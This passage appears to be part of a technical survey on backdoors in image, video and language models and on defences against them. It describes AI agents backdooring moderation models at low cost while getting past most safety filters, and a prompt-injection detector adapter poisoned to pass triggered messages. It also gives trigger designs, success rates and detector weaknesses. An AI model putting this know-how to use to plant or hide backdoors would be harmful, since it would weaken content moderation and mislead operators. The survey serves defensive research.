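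The other two models answer questions about documents. After the edits, they gave the attacker's answer, "1337", to between 78% and 100% of questions about triggered images. The lowest figure came from a set of shop receipts, many of them long and narrow. Even when the attack failed on these receipts, the model returned a garbled version of "1337" instead of the correct answer.

Each completed backdoor cost about $10 to $30 in fees for the agent. The backdoors for the moderation models took from 1 hour to 2 hours 22 minutes to complete. Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one run, in which a Mythos agent was working on LlavaGuard.

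EvilEdit can already alter an image generator in seconds, so the more important change is in the skill an attacker needs. Earlier attackers needed a method designed for a particular kind of model, whereas these agents worked out different edits for different models. But the agents used tools and a scoring system built by Dabholkar and colleagues, and an attacker without that expertise might do worse.

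An operator could easily overlook such a backdoor. Even the unaltered moderation models scored only about 0.5 to 0.8 on the benchmarks, so a missed unsafe picture would look like an ordinary mistake.

The danger to an image-generation service depends on which images the model checks. If it checks photographs that customers upload for editing, an attacker can add the trigger to an upload. If it checks only images the service generates, the generator would have to produce the faint trigger itself, which would be much harder, judging by how badly fine patterns survived in Lu and colleagues' tests with Stable Diffusion.

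Many users compress a model's weights to save memory, and Dabholkar and colleagues tested whether two levels of compression would remove backdoors. One ShieldGemma backdoor survived both levels, and one in QwenGuard disappeared at the stronger level with little effect on ordinary answers. In most other cases the backdoor stopped working, but the model also became much less reliable and sometimes produced nonsense.

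An agent with read-only access to the weights did better, identifying every backdoored model without flagging any clean ones. This is encouraging, but all the backdoors came from small, concentrated edits, which leave unusual values in a few layers. Training a backdoor into a model may spread the changes more widely.

### Language-model adapters

An image service may also use a language model, for example to expand a short request into a detailed prompt or to reject requests that break its rules. Developers often adapt such models with LoRA adapters, as they do with image generators. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) backdoored an adapter for a small, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The adapter was meant to detect prompt injection, text that tries to make an AI system ignore its instructions. When a message began with a particular reference to a technical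 standard, the adapter labelled it harmless.

The attack needed 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training set. It then succeeded every time, and the adapter remained about 95% accurate on ordinary messages. Success depended sharply on the number of examples:

| Poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 15 | 31% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 25 | 100% |

A larger version of the model was easier to attack. With 7 billion parameters, it reached 58% after only five poisoned examples.

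These results differ from those for image adapters, where training on poisoned data alone almost always failed in Lyu and colleagues' tests. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Lelle's adapter has to choose between two answers, while an image adapter has to draw a different object. A reference to a technical standard also stands out from an ordinary message far more than "cool car" does from "car".

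Lelle changed only the training data and used an ordinary training method. Someone who could slip a few dozen examples into a small public dataset might therefore be able to attack a text filter. But the 25 examples were all alike, so a developer who read a set of about 570 messages could notice them.

The finished backdoor responded to more than its exact trigger. References to any standard in the same family, known as RFCs, activated it 96% of the time, while similar references to other standards did so 17% of the time. A small Llama model learned a much broader rule and responded to about 90% of messages that began with the word "per". Ordinary users could activate that version by accident and would also be more likely to expose it.

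### Video generators

An attacker can also hide the target in a video, because frames that are harmless individually can have a harmful meaning in sequence. *BadVideo* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presented the first backdoor attack on text-to-video models. The trigger is in the prompt, and the video still shows the scene the user requested. In one version, an offensive word appears in two halves at different moments. In another, a billboard in the background gradually changes from a political message to an insult. In the third, the surroundings slowly turn dark and unsettling.

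The team attacked two open models, LaVie and Open-Sora. People who watched the triggered videos found the attacker's content in 80% to 94% of them. Ordinary videos were about as good as before. The triggered videos kept the requested content 71% to 76% of the time, compared with 79% to 90% for models given the same fine-tuning without a backdoor.

Checking the frames one at a time would miss most of these videos. GPT-4o detected 2% of them from a single frame. With all 16 frames and an explicit warning that harmful content might develop over time, it detected 52%. Two specialised moderation models detected none, because their categories did not include content that changes over time. These detectors date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models might do better, but they would still have to examine many frames together, which takes more computation.

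Wang, Zhu and colleagues put the cost of the attack at $6.33. This covers the computing time for making 200 poisoned videos, but not the fine-tuning that puts the backdoor into the model. The full cost would be higher, though still tiny compared with the cost of training a video model from scratch.

Interactive video models also take steering commands as input, generating a scene continuously as the user moves through it. Developers use them for games, driving simulation and robotics. *BadAction* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a short sequence of camera movements as the trigger. After that sequence, the picture froze and no longer responded to any commands. The attack succeeded in 91.0% of tests according to an automatic measure of movement, and in 89.6% according to human viewers.

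A trigger made of movements is easy to deliver, since a player or a simulated car might perform it by accident. It also worked much better than triggers in other inputs. A text trigger succeeded in 30% of tests, and the best image trigger in 69%. Wang, Dai and colleagues found the reverse in their image-editing model, where text triggers were far stronger than image triggers, so defenders can't assume that the same input is the most vulnerable in every model.

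Wu and colleagues' attack appears to reduce the quality of ordinary videos, although they write that it preserves quality. The video equivalent of FID, for which lower is also better, rose from 346 to 759. The other backdoor attacks they compare it with did similar or greater damage to the same model. Some of the decline may come from fine-tuning on only 100 clips. Whatever the cause, a buyer who compared the altered model with the original would have good reason to reject it.

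A frozen picture is also easy to notice, so this attack would mainly disrupt a service. A subtler change could do more harm in a driving simulator, where engineers might judge safety from false scenes. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 attack called BadDreamer that targets video models for autonomous driving.

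## Detecting triggered prompts and noise while the model runs

An input-level defence checks each request for signs of a trigger while the model is in use. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target in advance. Most of these methods compare a request with ordinary ones, using a signal such as the starting noise, the finished images or the model's internal activity.

Researchers usually score the detectors by accuracy or by AUROC. Accuracy is the share of inputs the detector classifies correctly. AUROC is the chance that it gives a random triggered input a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 50% on both measures when half the test inputs contain triggers. A detector can have a high AUROC but poor accuracy if its alarm threshold is too high or too low.

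### Unusual starting noise

The noise for an ordinary generation follows a bell curve centred on zero, and blending a picture into it changes the curve's shape. *DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counts how many noise values fall into each range and scores how far the counts differ from those for clean noise. The threshold is three standard deviations above the average score for clean noise, which lets more than 99.8% of clean samples through.

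Suppose an attacker's noise is 40% trigger picture and 60% random noise. Clean noise for a 32 × 32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values, and about 140 of them lie above 2 or below −2. In the blended noise, at most about a dozen would lie outside that range. Sui and colleagues tested DisDet on earlier attacks, and it caught all of their triggered noise. However, they also trained a trigger that almost always passed DisDet's check, and TrojFlow's triggers should pass too, because they are ordinary random noise.

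DisDet's check takes very little compute because it doesn't run the model, but few operators need it. Operators who draw their own noise already know that it is clean, and the check can't detect a trigger in the prompt, which leaves the noise unchanged. DisDet is useful mainly when the noise comes from software or customers that the operator doesn't trust. *TERD* (2024) also calculates how likely the noise would be if it contained the trigger, but the defender must first recover the trigger from the model's weights.

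### Outputs that stay too similar

*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a check for defenders who can see only a model's inputs and outputs. The check makes several slightly different versions of the input, generates an image from each and measures how similar the images are. If a trigger controls the output, the images should stay alike even when the rest of the input changes.

UFID adds a little fresh noise to a noise input, or appends unrelated phrases such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer" to a prompt. With these additions, a clean model should produce very different pictures of a boat on a lake, whereas a model with the Rickrolling backdoor would keep producing Rick Astley. An image encoder such as CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, and UFID calculates the overall similarity from all the pairs. The defender chooses the similarity threshold using a small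 set of ordinary inputs.

The method worked best on noise triggers, with an AUROC of 96% to 100%. For prompt triggers, the AUROC was 94% to 96% on a prompt version of VillanDiffusion, which replaces the whole image, but only 81% to 82% on the personalisation attack. That attack changes one object, so the rest of the picture can still vary and the images look less suspicious.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID works less well when the attacker's images are as varied as ordinary ones, and name BadT2I as an example. Their mathematical argument has the same limit because they assume that triggered outputs vary less than clean ones.

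### Attention maps and neuron activity

A defender with white-box access can look inside the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, noticed that a trigger affects the attention maps of the other words in the prompt. Normally each word's map shows where its subject appears in the image. To force the target into the picture, a trigger has to suppress the other words, and their maps start to resemble its own. The simpler of T2IShield's two tests measures this with one number:

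F = (1/L) · Σ ‖M_i − M̄‖

M_i is token i's map averaged over the denoising steps, M̄ is the average of all the maps, and L is the number of tokens. A low F means the maps are alike. Suppose an image has only two regions and the prompt has two words, "cow" and "buffalo". If the maps are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), their average is (0.5, 0.5) and F is 0.42. If a trigger changes the maps to (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), F falls to 0.07.

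Many ordinary and triggered prompts had similar values of F, so Wang and colleagues added a finer test that examines how the maps vary together. They trained it on 3,000 ordinary and 3,000 triggered prompts. T2IShield's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of triggers caught, was 88.9%. The triggered training prompts came from Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, the two attacks also used in the evaluation, so this score is weak evidence of how the method would handle an unfamiliar attack. The group's later method, *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), tracks how attention changes over the denoising steps.

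*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces NaviT2I, which looks for a single word with too much influence. It masks one word at a time and measures how the model's neuron activity changes. Masking an important ordinary word also has a large effect, so NaviT2I adjusts for how much the prompt's meaning has changed. For example, removing a zero-width space from a triggered prompt in a BadT2I model would turn the cat back into a dog, even though the space adds no meaning.

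This influence is already visible in the first denoising step, so NaviT2I doesn't have to generate a whole image. The NaviT2I paper reports an average AUROC of 96.3% across eight attacks, using 3.8% to 16.7% of the computation that other methods needed.

### The response to scaled attention

Some attacks leave weaker traces in normal operation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, a paper from April, therefore disturbed the model on purpose and measured its response. Their method, SET, multiplies the cross-attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax:

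softmax(λ · QKᵀ/√d) · V

A factor λ above 1 exaggerates the differences between words, and a factor below 1 reduces them. Suppose two words score 1 and 0 in some region of the image. The higher-scoring word normally gets a share of 0.73, which falls to 0.55 when λ is 0.2 and rises to almost 1 when λ is 7. If a trigger scores 4 and the other word 0, the trigger's share starts at 0.98, so it falls to 0.69 when λ is 0.2 but can barely rise when λ is 7. Using factors both above and below 1 therefore gives the detector more information.

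SET applies five factors during the first five denoising steps and records how far each one moves the output of the attention layers. It learns the region where normal responses fall from 1,000 ordinary prompts, and flags any prompt whose response falls outside it. Li, Li and colleagues also prove that small changes in λ will separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones, but the proof assumes that the two kinds differ in sensitivity, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

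Across five attacks, SET averaged an AUROC of 95.1% and an accuracy of 84.8%. The gap between the two measures was widest for IBA, an attack that uses sentence structure as its trigger. SET's AUROC on IBA was 92.9% but its accuracy was only 64.9%, which means it ranked the prompts well but used the wrong threshold to separate them.

SET is also very sensitive to its settings. Its AUROC was 95.1% when it was trained on 1,000 ordinary prompts, but 61.8% with 800 and 44.5% with 1,200, which is worse than guessing. A real defender has no triggered prompts to tune the settings on, so the 95.1% figure may be too optimistic.

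### NDDL step by step

In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (September 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues argue that a detector designed around one symptom will struggle with attacks that produce another. Their method, Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning (NDDL), models how ordinary generations develop and flags any generation that develops differently. In 1,000 ordinary generations, they found that the amount of change between steps followed much the same course whatever the prompt was about.

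NDDL first records the cross-attention, the latent and the predicted noise at every step, and reduces them to a list of measurements, r_t. For attention, these include how concentrated it is and how much of it each word receives. For the latent and the noise, they include overall size, the balance of coarse and fine detail, and how much each has changed since the previous step.

A small neural network, G, then learns to predict how the measurements will change:

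predicted r_(t+1) = r_t + G(r_t, t)

The step number t is an input because normal changes are larger at some stages than at others. The defender trains G using the suspect model and only ordinary prompts, so no clean copy of the model or example of an attack is needed.

To check a new prompt, NDDL compares each prediction with the actual values. The error is the average squared difference over all the measurements. Suppose there are two measurements, currently 1.0 and 0.4, and the network predicts 0.9 and 0.6 for the next step. If the actual values are 0.9 and 0.7, the error is (0² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.005. If a trigger pushes them to 0.5 and 1.0, the error is (0.4² + 0.4²) / 2 = 0.16.

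NDDL averages these errors over windows of five steps and takes the highest average as the prompt's score. This matters because a backdoor may disturb only part of the generation. If the errors were 0.16 in one window and 0.005 in the other 45 steps, the score would be 0.16, whereas the average over all 50 steps would be about 0.02.

The alarm threshold is μ + m · σ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores for a separate set of ordinary prompts, and the defender chooses m. If μ is 0.010, σ is 0.005 and m is 3, the threshold is 0.025.

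When a prompt's score exceeds the threshold, NDDL tries to find the trigger. It replaces each word in turn, trying several substitutes that carry little meaning, such as "the" or "with", and recalculates the score each time. If the score typically falls by more than a second threshold, the replaced word is probably part of the trigger. Before the search, the defender discards any substitutes that noticeably alter the scores of ordinary prompts, because they could cause misleading changes. NDDL identified the complete trigger in 98.8% of prompts with single-token triggers and 89.2% of those with sentence triggers.

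Detection using attention, latents or noise alone was only 59% to 64% accurate in tests on BadT2I, compared with 99% using all three together. Steps 16 to 30 of 50 were the most informative. A detector that relies on them can stop a suspicious generation before it finishes, but only after more than half the steps. NDDL's mathematical guarantee of detection applies only if the backdoor disturbs a step by more than twice the network's largest error on ordinary steps, so a subtler attack could escape detection.

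### What each check requires

Among these detectors, only DisDet and UFID work without access to the model's internal activity. The table leaves out the resources needed to prepare a detector, such as those for training NDDL's network.

| Method | What the defender must see | Work for each request |
|---|---|---|
| DisDet | The starting noise | Counting noise values |
| UFID | The input and the resulting images | About four extra images |
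| T2IShield | Attention maps | Reading the maps during one normal generation |
| NaviT2I | Neuron activity | Roughly one denoising step for each word |
| SET | Attention layers, which the defender must also be able to change | About 30 denoising steps |
| NDDL | Attention, latents and predicted noise | Taking measurements during one normal generation |

The figures for NaviT2I and SET are derived from how the methods work, not from measured running times. Li, Liu and colleagues give no running times for NDDL. Its detection stage should add little time, but finding the trigger is slow. Testing five replacements for each word of a 12-word prompt would take 60 more runs.

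Guan and colleagues found that UFID slowed Stable Diffusion only slightly, because modern samplers need only a small number of denoising steps per image, such as 25. The operator still has to generate about five images for each one a customer receives.

### How the detectors compare

Li, Liu and colleagues compared NDDL with four other detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 with the trigger for each of five attacks. One of the other detectors, STEDF, comes from *STEDiff*, which also introduced STEBA, one of the five attacks. STEDF checks for unusual concentrations in the weights and uneven behaviour across the denoising steps. The table shows accuracy.

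| Detector | BadT2I | EvilEdit | MasqLoRA | Rickrolling | STEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 71.5% | 62.5% | 68.1% | 62.0% | 52.7% |
| T2IShield | 84.8% | 85.3% | 81.3% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| NaviT2I | 96.3% | 94.8% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 79.8% |
| STEDF | 99.3% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 96.2% | 89.3% |
| NDDL | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.8% |

NDDL was at most two percentage points better than STEDF on three of the attacks, and slightly worse on BadT2I. It was clearly better only on STEBA, where it made about a third as many mistakes as STEDF. The results on Stable Diffusion XL were similar, with NDDL's accuracy ranging from 97.2% to 98.7%.

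All the detectors in the next comparison did worse on newer model designs. Li, Liu and colleagues put the Rickrolling backdoor into Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a diffusion transformer. NDDL's accuracy was 91.2%, NaviT2I's was 83.8% and UFID's was 42.2%, which is worse than guessing. On PixArt-α, another diffusion transformer, they scored 92.3%, 85.5% and 52.5%. NDDL was still the most accurate, but it made several times as many mistakes as on the older models. Because they tested only one attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5, it is hard to know how far the result would apply to other attacks.

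The SET paper also compared several of these detectors, and some of its results are very different from those in the NDDL paper. NaviT2I's accuracy against EvilEdit was 61.2% in the SET paper and 94.8% in the NDDL paper. The better version of T2IShield scored 49.7%, compared with 85.3% in the NDDL paper. NaviT2I's accuracy against Rickrolling was about 88% in both.

The prompts may explain part of the difference. Li, Li and colleagues used captions from COCO, a collection of photographs with descriptions, and another group found that EvilEdit stopped working on long COCO captions. If the trigger is present but has no effect, a detector has little to detect, but the test still counts failing to flag the prompt as a mistake. This can't be the whole explanation, because the NDDL tests used prompts from real users, which can also be long.

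Each paper found its own method best overall, and neither compared NDDL with SET. NDDL has the strongest published results of the detectors described here, but an independent test of the detectors on the same models and prompts would be much better evidence.

### Rewriting every prompt

In *PEPPER*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025), who tested EvilEdit on COCO captions, use a language model to rewrite every prompt before it reaches the image generator, without trying to decide which prompts contain triggers. Because the defence changes only the prompts, it needs no access to the weights.

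Replacing words with close synonyms isn't enough, because a backdoor often affects related words too. In one example, the trigger "beautiful cat" produced a zebra, and so did "pretty neko" ("neko" is Japanese for cat). PEPPER therefore looks for wording that is distant in meaning but describes a similar picture, such as "beige beverage" for "latte". It also adds small details to the prompt, because longer prompts tend to weaken a trigger's effect.

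An earlier paper from the group, *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024), had disrupted triggers with small changes such as misspelling "beautiful car" as "beautful car". This can damage the request, for instance by turning "cat" into "car" or "pen" into "pan". The two methods met in a test of EvilEdit with the trigger "mb pen". CLIP judged the share of images that showed the attacker's target:

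| Change to the prompt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Synonyms | 100% |
| Simple paraphrase | 100% |
| The group's earlier method | 63% |
| PEPPER | 1% |

PEPPER also reduced the success of Rickrolling and Textual Inversion to zero on COCO captions. The Rickrolling result is unsurprising, since its triggers were rare characters that a language model would probably drop when rewriting a sentence. PEPPER's main failure was against a VillanDiffusion backdoor with the trigger "latte coffee", which still succeeded 81% of the time. Adding UFID cut this to 9%, because that backdoor replaces the whole image, producing the kind of repetition UFID detects.

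Chew and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the main tests, but Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did almost as well. An operator could run such a model on its own computers without sending customers' prompts to another company.

The disadvantage is that PEPPER rewrites every customer's request to protect against a few triggers. FID was between 32 and 43 with PEPPER, compared with 23 to 38 for T2IShield, so the images were generally further from real photographs. Rewriting also works poorly for requests that name a particular person or product, because a looser description could lose what the customer wanted. Since PEPPER raises no alarms, the operator may never learn that the model has a backdoor.

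### Why most alarms would be false

Tests with equal numbers of triggered and ordinary prompts make alarms look much more reliable than they would be in a real service, where triggers are probably rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of one million prompts contain a trigger, and that the detector catches 98% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag 98 triggered prompts and 19,998 ordinary ones, so only about 0.5% of its alarms would be correct.

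| | Triggered prompts | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 98 | 19,998 |
| No alarm | 2 | 979,902 |

The detector raises about 20,000 false alarms and 98 real ones, so only one alarm in 205 is real. In a test with 1,000 triggered prompts and 1,000 clean ones, it would raise 980 real alarms and 20 false ones, so 98% of its alarms would be real.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one in 10,000 ordinary prompts. A test with 1,000 ordinary prompts is too small to show a rate that low. Even if it produced no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms in a million prompts.

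The operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. If NDDL's scores for ordinary prompts followed a bell curve, increasing m from 2 to 3 would cut the false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 0.13%. But real scores may include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, and a higher threshold also lets more triggers through.

### Using the alarms

Refusing every flagged prompt would mean rejecting almost 20,000 ordinary requests to stop 98 triggered ones, which few commercial services would accept. But a small design studio running 200 prompts a day would get about four false alarms, and someone could look at each flagged image.

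A large service could apply PEPPER's prompt rewriting to only the flagged prompts and generate those images again. An honest customer whose prompt was flagged would receive a slightly different picture instead of a refusal, and the service would need about 20,000 rewrites instead of a million.

The operator could also run a second detector on the flagged prompts. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 96 real alarms and 400 false ones would remain, so roughly one in five would be real. But an unusual, harmless prompt might confuse both detectors, particularly if both examine attention. Combining methods that use different signals, such as NDDL and UFID, would probably help more than combining two similar ones.

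T2IShield has a slower check that could serve the same purpose. It splits a flagged prompt in half and generates an image from one half, then from the other if necessary. If either image resembles the original, the check keeps splitting that half until it finds the trigger. If neither does, it treats the alarm as false. Wang and colleagues considered this too slow to run on every prompt, but it should clear most false alarms after two images. Checking 20,000 alarms would then take about 40,000 extra images, or 4% of the service's normal output. The method suits backdoors that replace the whole picture. When a backdoor swaps only one object, halving the prompt changes the rest of the scene, so the new images may no longer resemble the original.

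Patterns across many alarms could reveal more than any single alarm. NaviT2I and NDDL can both point to the suspected word. False alarms should involve many different words, while alarms from a backdoor keep pointing to the same one. In the example, the trigger causes 98 alarms in 100 prompts, whereas an ordinary word in as many prompts would cause about two. Comparing alarms would not work against an attacker who used the trigger only once or twice, or whose trigger was a sentence structure instead of a word.

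The operator can test a suspected word by running the same prompts from the same starting noise with and without it. If the attacker's target appears only when the word is present, the operator can block the word immediately. Continuing to use the model would still be risky, because one model can contain many backdoors, and the others may have triggers nobody has typed yet.

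## Finding and removing a backdoor in the model's weights

A model-level defence looks for the backdoor itself, so it can work before anyone has used the trigger. The defender has to decide whether the model is backdoored, recover the trigger, and remove the behaviour without spoiling ordinary images. Removal matters only to someone who wants to keep the model, such as a company that would lose months of fine-tuning by deleting it. A studio that had just downloaded a suspect checkpoint could simply delete it.

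Most of this research concerns noise triggers, because they leave a regular trace in the weights. In BadDiffusion, for example, the network learns to predict the ordinary noise plus a multiple of the trigger. A defender can search for a pattern that the network treats this way, a step called trigger inversion, and use the result to judge whether the model is backdoored.

### Searching for a shift in the noise

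An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, presented the first method for both detecting and removing backdoors in diffusion models. The search adds a candidate shift τ to random noise ε and feeds the sum to the network at the first denoising step, T. Over many draws, the ordinary noise averages out to zero. If τ is the trigger, a fixed share of it should remain in the network's average output, so the search minimises:

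‖average of ε_θ(ε + τ, T) − λ · τ‖

The share is λ, which An and colleagues set at 0.5 after trying values from 0 to 1 on some of their models. Suppose the trigger raises a pixel by 0.8. With λ at 0.5 and the right τ, the average output at that pixel is 0.4 and the error is zero. If the average output were 0.7, the error would be 0.3. Using the model's weights but no images, the computer works out which small change to each pixel of τ would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats.

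The search for a trigger returns some pattern even for a clean model, so the defender has to test the result. An and colleagues add this pattern, τ, to 16 noise samples and generate an image from each. A backdoored model tends to produce 16 near-copies of the target, while a clean model usually produces poor images because the shift is unfamiliar. The test therefore measures how much the images differ from each other and how noisy they look. The defender can set the detection threshold using clean models alone, or train a small classifier on clean models and models with known backdoors.

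The team tested 151 clean models and 296 that they or other researchers had backdoored with BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion. The classifier was 98% to 100% accurate, even though it was never trained on examples of the attack being tested. A threshold on image similarity alone was 92% to 100% accurate.

### Retraining the model to ignore the shift

To repair a model, An and colleagues keep a frozen copy of it and train the original to minimise:

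‖ε_θ(ε + τ) − ε_old(ε)‖ + ‖ε_θ(ε) − ε_old(ε)‖ + L_training

Here ε_old is the frozen copy's prediction. The first term trains the model to respond to triggered noise as the frozen copy responds to clean noise, and the second keeps the model's response to clean noise the same. L_training is the usual training error on clean images.

Without that last term, 20 updates were enough to disable the attacker's trigger, but a new search found a different trigger that still produced the target. The model had learned to ignore one pattern but still had the backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning alone, on a tenth of the original data, left the ASR close to 100%, while the full method reduced it to zero within five passes through the data.

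The clean images can come from the original training set or from the suspect model, which still makes good images from clean noise. The repair removed the backdoor equally well with either source. Across attacks and model types, it cut the ASR by 96% to 100%. FID worsened by 3% on average, with results ranging from 31% better to 17% worse. The repair worked even though the recovered trigger usually differed from the attacker's.

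### One formula for several attacks

The right value of λ depends on the attack, which the defender does not know. *TERD* avoids having to guess it. The method describes BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion with one formula:

x_t = a(t) · x_target + b(t) · ε + c(t) · r

The defender can read a and b from the model's ordinary noise schedule. Only the attacker knows c, but it must rise from 0 to 1, because the process starts at the target and ends at noise containing the whole trigger r. In all three attacks, the network's prediction differs from ε by some multiple of r, which may be zero. TERD cancels this unknown multiple by comparing two draws of noise, ε_1 and ε_2:

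‖[ε_θ(x_1, t) − ε_1] − [ε_θ(x_2, t) − ε_2]‖ − w · ‖r‖

Here x_1 and x_2 are the two noisy inputs, both containing the candidate trigger. If the trigger adds 0.4 to the prediction at some pixel, both brackets contain 0.4 and the difference is zero. The last term, with weight w, favours larger triggers because the search could otherwise settle on no trigger.

The defender doesn't know the target either. They therefore start the search at steps so noisy that the target hardly matters, and use random noise in its place. After finding a rough trigger, they generate a rough target with a fast ten-step sampler and use that target to refine the trigger.

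*TERD* decides whether a model is backdoored by examining the recovered trigger, which should be close to zero for a clean model. It uses the KL divergence to measure how far the trigger moves the noise away from its usual bell curve. If the spread of the noise stays the same, the divergence at a pixel shifted by r is r²/2, so a shift of 0.5 across the whole image would give an average of 0.125. The same shift in a grey box covering 196 of 1,024 pixels would give an average of only 0.024, but the values would differ sharply between the box and its surroundings. TERD therefore checks both the average and the variance. Because it examines the trigger rather than the images, it can also detect attacks that target a whole class, such as horses, whose images are not near-copies.

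TERD classified every model correctly in its main tests, which used 100 clean and 120 backdoored CIFAR-10 models. The detector also worked without retraining on models that generate larger pictures of faces. Recovering a trigger took 11 to 24 minutes on one A100, less than 1% of the time needed to train the model. TERD does not repair the models it flags.

Elijah did much worse in these tests than in its own paper. Its results for clean and backdoored models average 76% on BadDiffusion, 50% on TrojDiff and 33% on VillanDiffusion. TERD's detector learned from only one version of BadDiffusion, whereas An and colleagues trained Elijah's on all the models from the other attacks. If Elijah was trained as narrowly in these tests, that could explain part of the difference.

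### Using more of the denoising steps

Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, worked out what λ should be at each step. For BadDiffusion, their formula simplifies to:

λ_t = √(1 − a_t) / (1 + √(1 − β_t))

At the noisiest step of Ho and colleagues' schedule, a_t is almost 0 and β_t is 0.02, so λ is 1/1.99, or about 0.50. Elijah's value was therefore right for BadDiffusion. VillanDiffusion trains a correction twice as large for deterministic samplers, so its λ should start near 1. This mismatch may be one reason Elijah did badly against that attack in later tests.

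Truong and Le's method, PureDiffusion, searches over the first 50 denoising steps instead of one. It then refines the trigger by comparing two draws of noise, much as TERD does. By the formula above, λ barely changes over those 50 steps, so the improvement probably comes more from the additional steps than from better values of λ.

PureDiffusion flags a model as backdoored if either the images or the recovered trigger look suspicious. The two checks have different weaknesses. When a backdoor had three targets, the image check caught 52% of the backdoored models and the trigger check caught 97%. When the attacker made the trigger resemble ordinary noise, the image check caught 97% and the trigger check caught 24%. Together they caught at least 97% in both cases.

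Truong and Le compared the three methods on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models, mostly for CIFAR-10. The standard triggers, such as a grey box, came from the original attacks. The difficult triggers included warning signs and a larger stop sign. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method caught.

| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Standard | 89.1% | 96.2% | 100% |
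| BadDiffusion | Difficult | 25.0% | 11.7% | 92.6% |
| TrojDiff | Standard | 43.2% | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | Difficult | 15.9% | 65.5% | 98.3% |
| VillanDiffusion | Standard | 11.5% | 88.9% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Difficult | 8.2% | 5.8% | 76.2% |

PureDiffusion wrongly flagged clean models only in the difficult VillanDiffusion test, at a rate of about 4%. The results suggest that the near-perfect scores in the Elijah and TERD papers depended partly on easy triggers. But Truong and Le chose the difficult triggers themselves, so their method may also do worse on triggers that someone else chooses.

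PureDiffusion's search takes about 40 seconds on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Truong and Le also describe a version for defenders who cannot see the weights, but it involves training a practice backdoor into a copy of the model, which a customer of a hosted service could not do. Like TERD, PureDiffusion detects backdoors without repairing them. Attackers can use its search to make their triggers more reliable.

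### Pruning the channels that respond to the trigger

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) searches directly for a trigger that makes the images alike. Even a clean model has some noise patterns that always lead to a black square or meaningless static, so Diff-Cleanse also measures each image's entropy, which is low for a plain colour and high for static, and steers the search away from both extremes. Detection was 97% to 100% accurate with this measure and 51% to 75% accurate without it.

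If at least half the images are nearly identical, Diff-Cleanse treats the model as backdoored and removes some of its channels, the parallel filters that make up each layer. It estimates a channel's importance by multiplying each weight by its gradient, which measures how strongly the model's error depends on that weight, and adding up the absolute values. For example, if a channel with weights of 0.2 and −0.1 has gradients of 3 and 2 on triggered noise, its importance there is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If its gradients on clean noise are 0.1 and 0.2, its importance there is only 0.04. Removing this channel should weaken the backdoor far more than it degrades ordinary images.

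Jiang and colleagues tested 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, using the same three attacks as An and colleagues. Removing 1% to 2% of the channels was enough to eliminate the backdoor. An existing pruning method, which removes the channels that matter least for ordinary images, had to remove 5% to 13%. Deleting individual weights instead of whole channels often let the backdoor return during later fine-tuning.

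After pruning, the team fine-tuned each model on 3,000 to 6,000 of its own images. The ASR fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Within each group of models, both pruning methods produced exactly the same drop, so the smallest drop probably reflects a weaker attack rather than a failed repair. FID rose by about 3 to 4 points. This damage seems greater than An and colleagues found, although they report relative changes, so the figures are not directly comparable. Their average increase of 3% would be only 0.3 points for a model with an FID of 10.

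Pruning takes about a minute, but the search and fine-tuning take longer. The search is slowest for BadDiffusion because it has to generate images with the original 1,000-step sampler.

### Why the search is harder for prompts

Elijah, TERD, PureDiffusion and Diff-Cleanse all look for noise triggers. *TERD* and Jiang et al. leave out prompt triggers, arguing that defenders can handle them by checking the text encoder or the generated images. But checking the encoder would miss BadT2I and EvilEdit, which leave it unchanged, and checking the images helps only after someone has used the trigger.

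Text triggers are harder to search for than noise triggers. A noise trigger is a grid of numbers, so a search can improve it through small changes, such as adjusting a pixel by 0.01. A prompt consists of separate tokens, which can't be adjusted gradually. A dictionary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, and testing them all at one pair a second would take almost 80 years. A defender could instead search among embeddings, which are lists of numbers, but the result might not correspond to anything a user could type.

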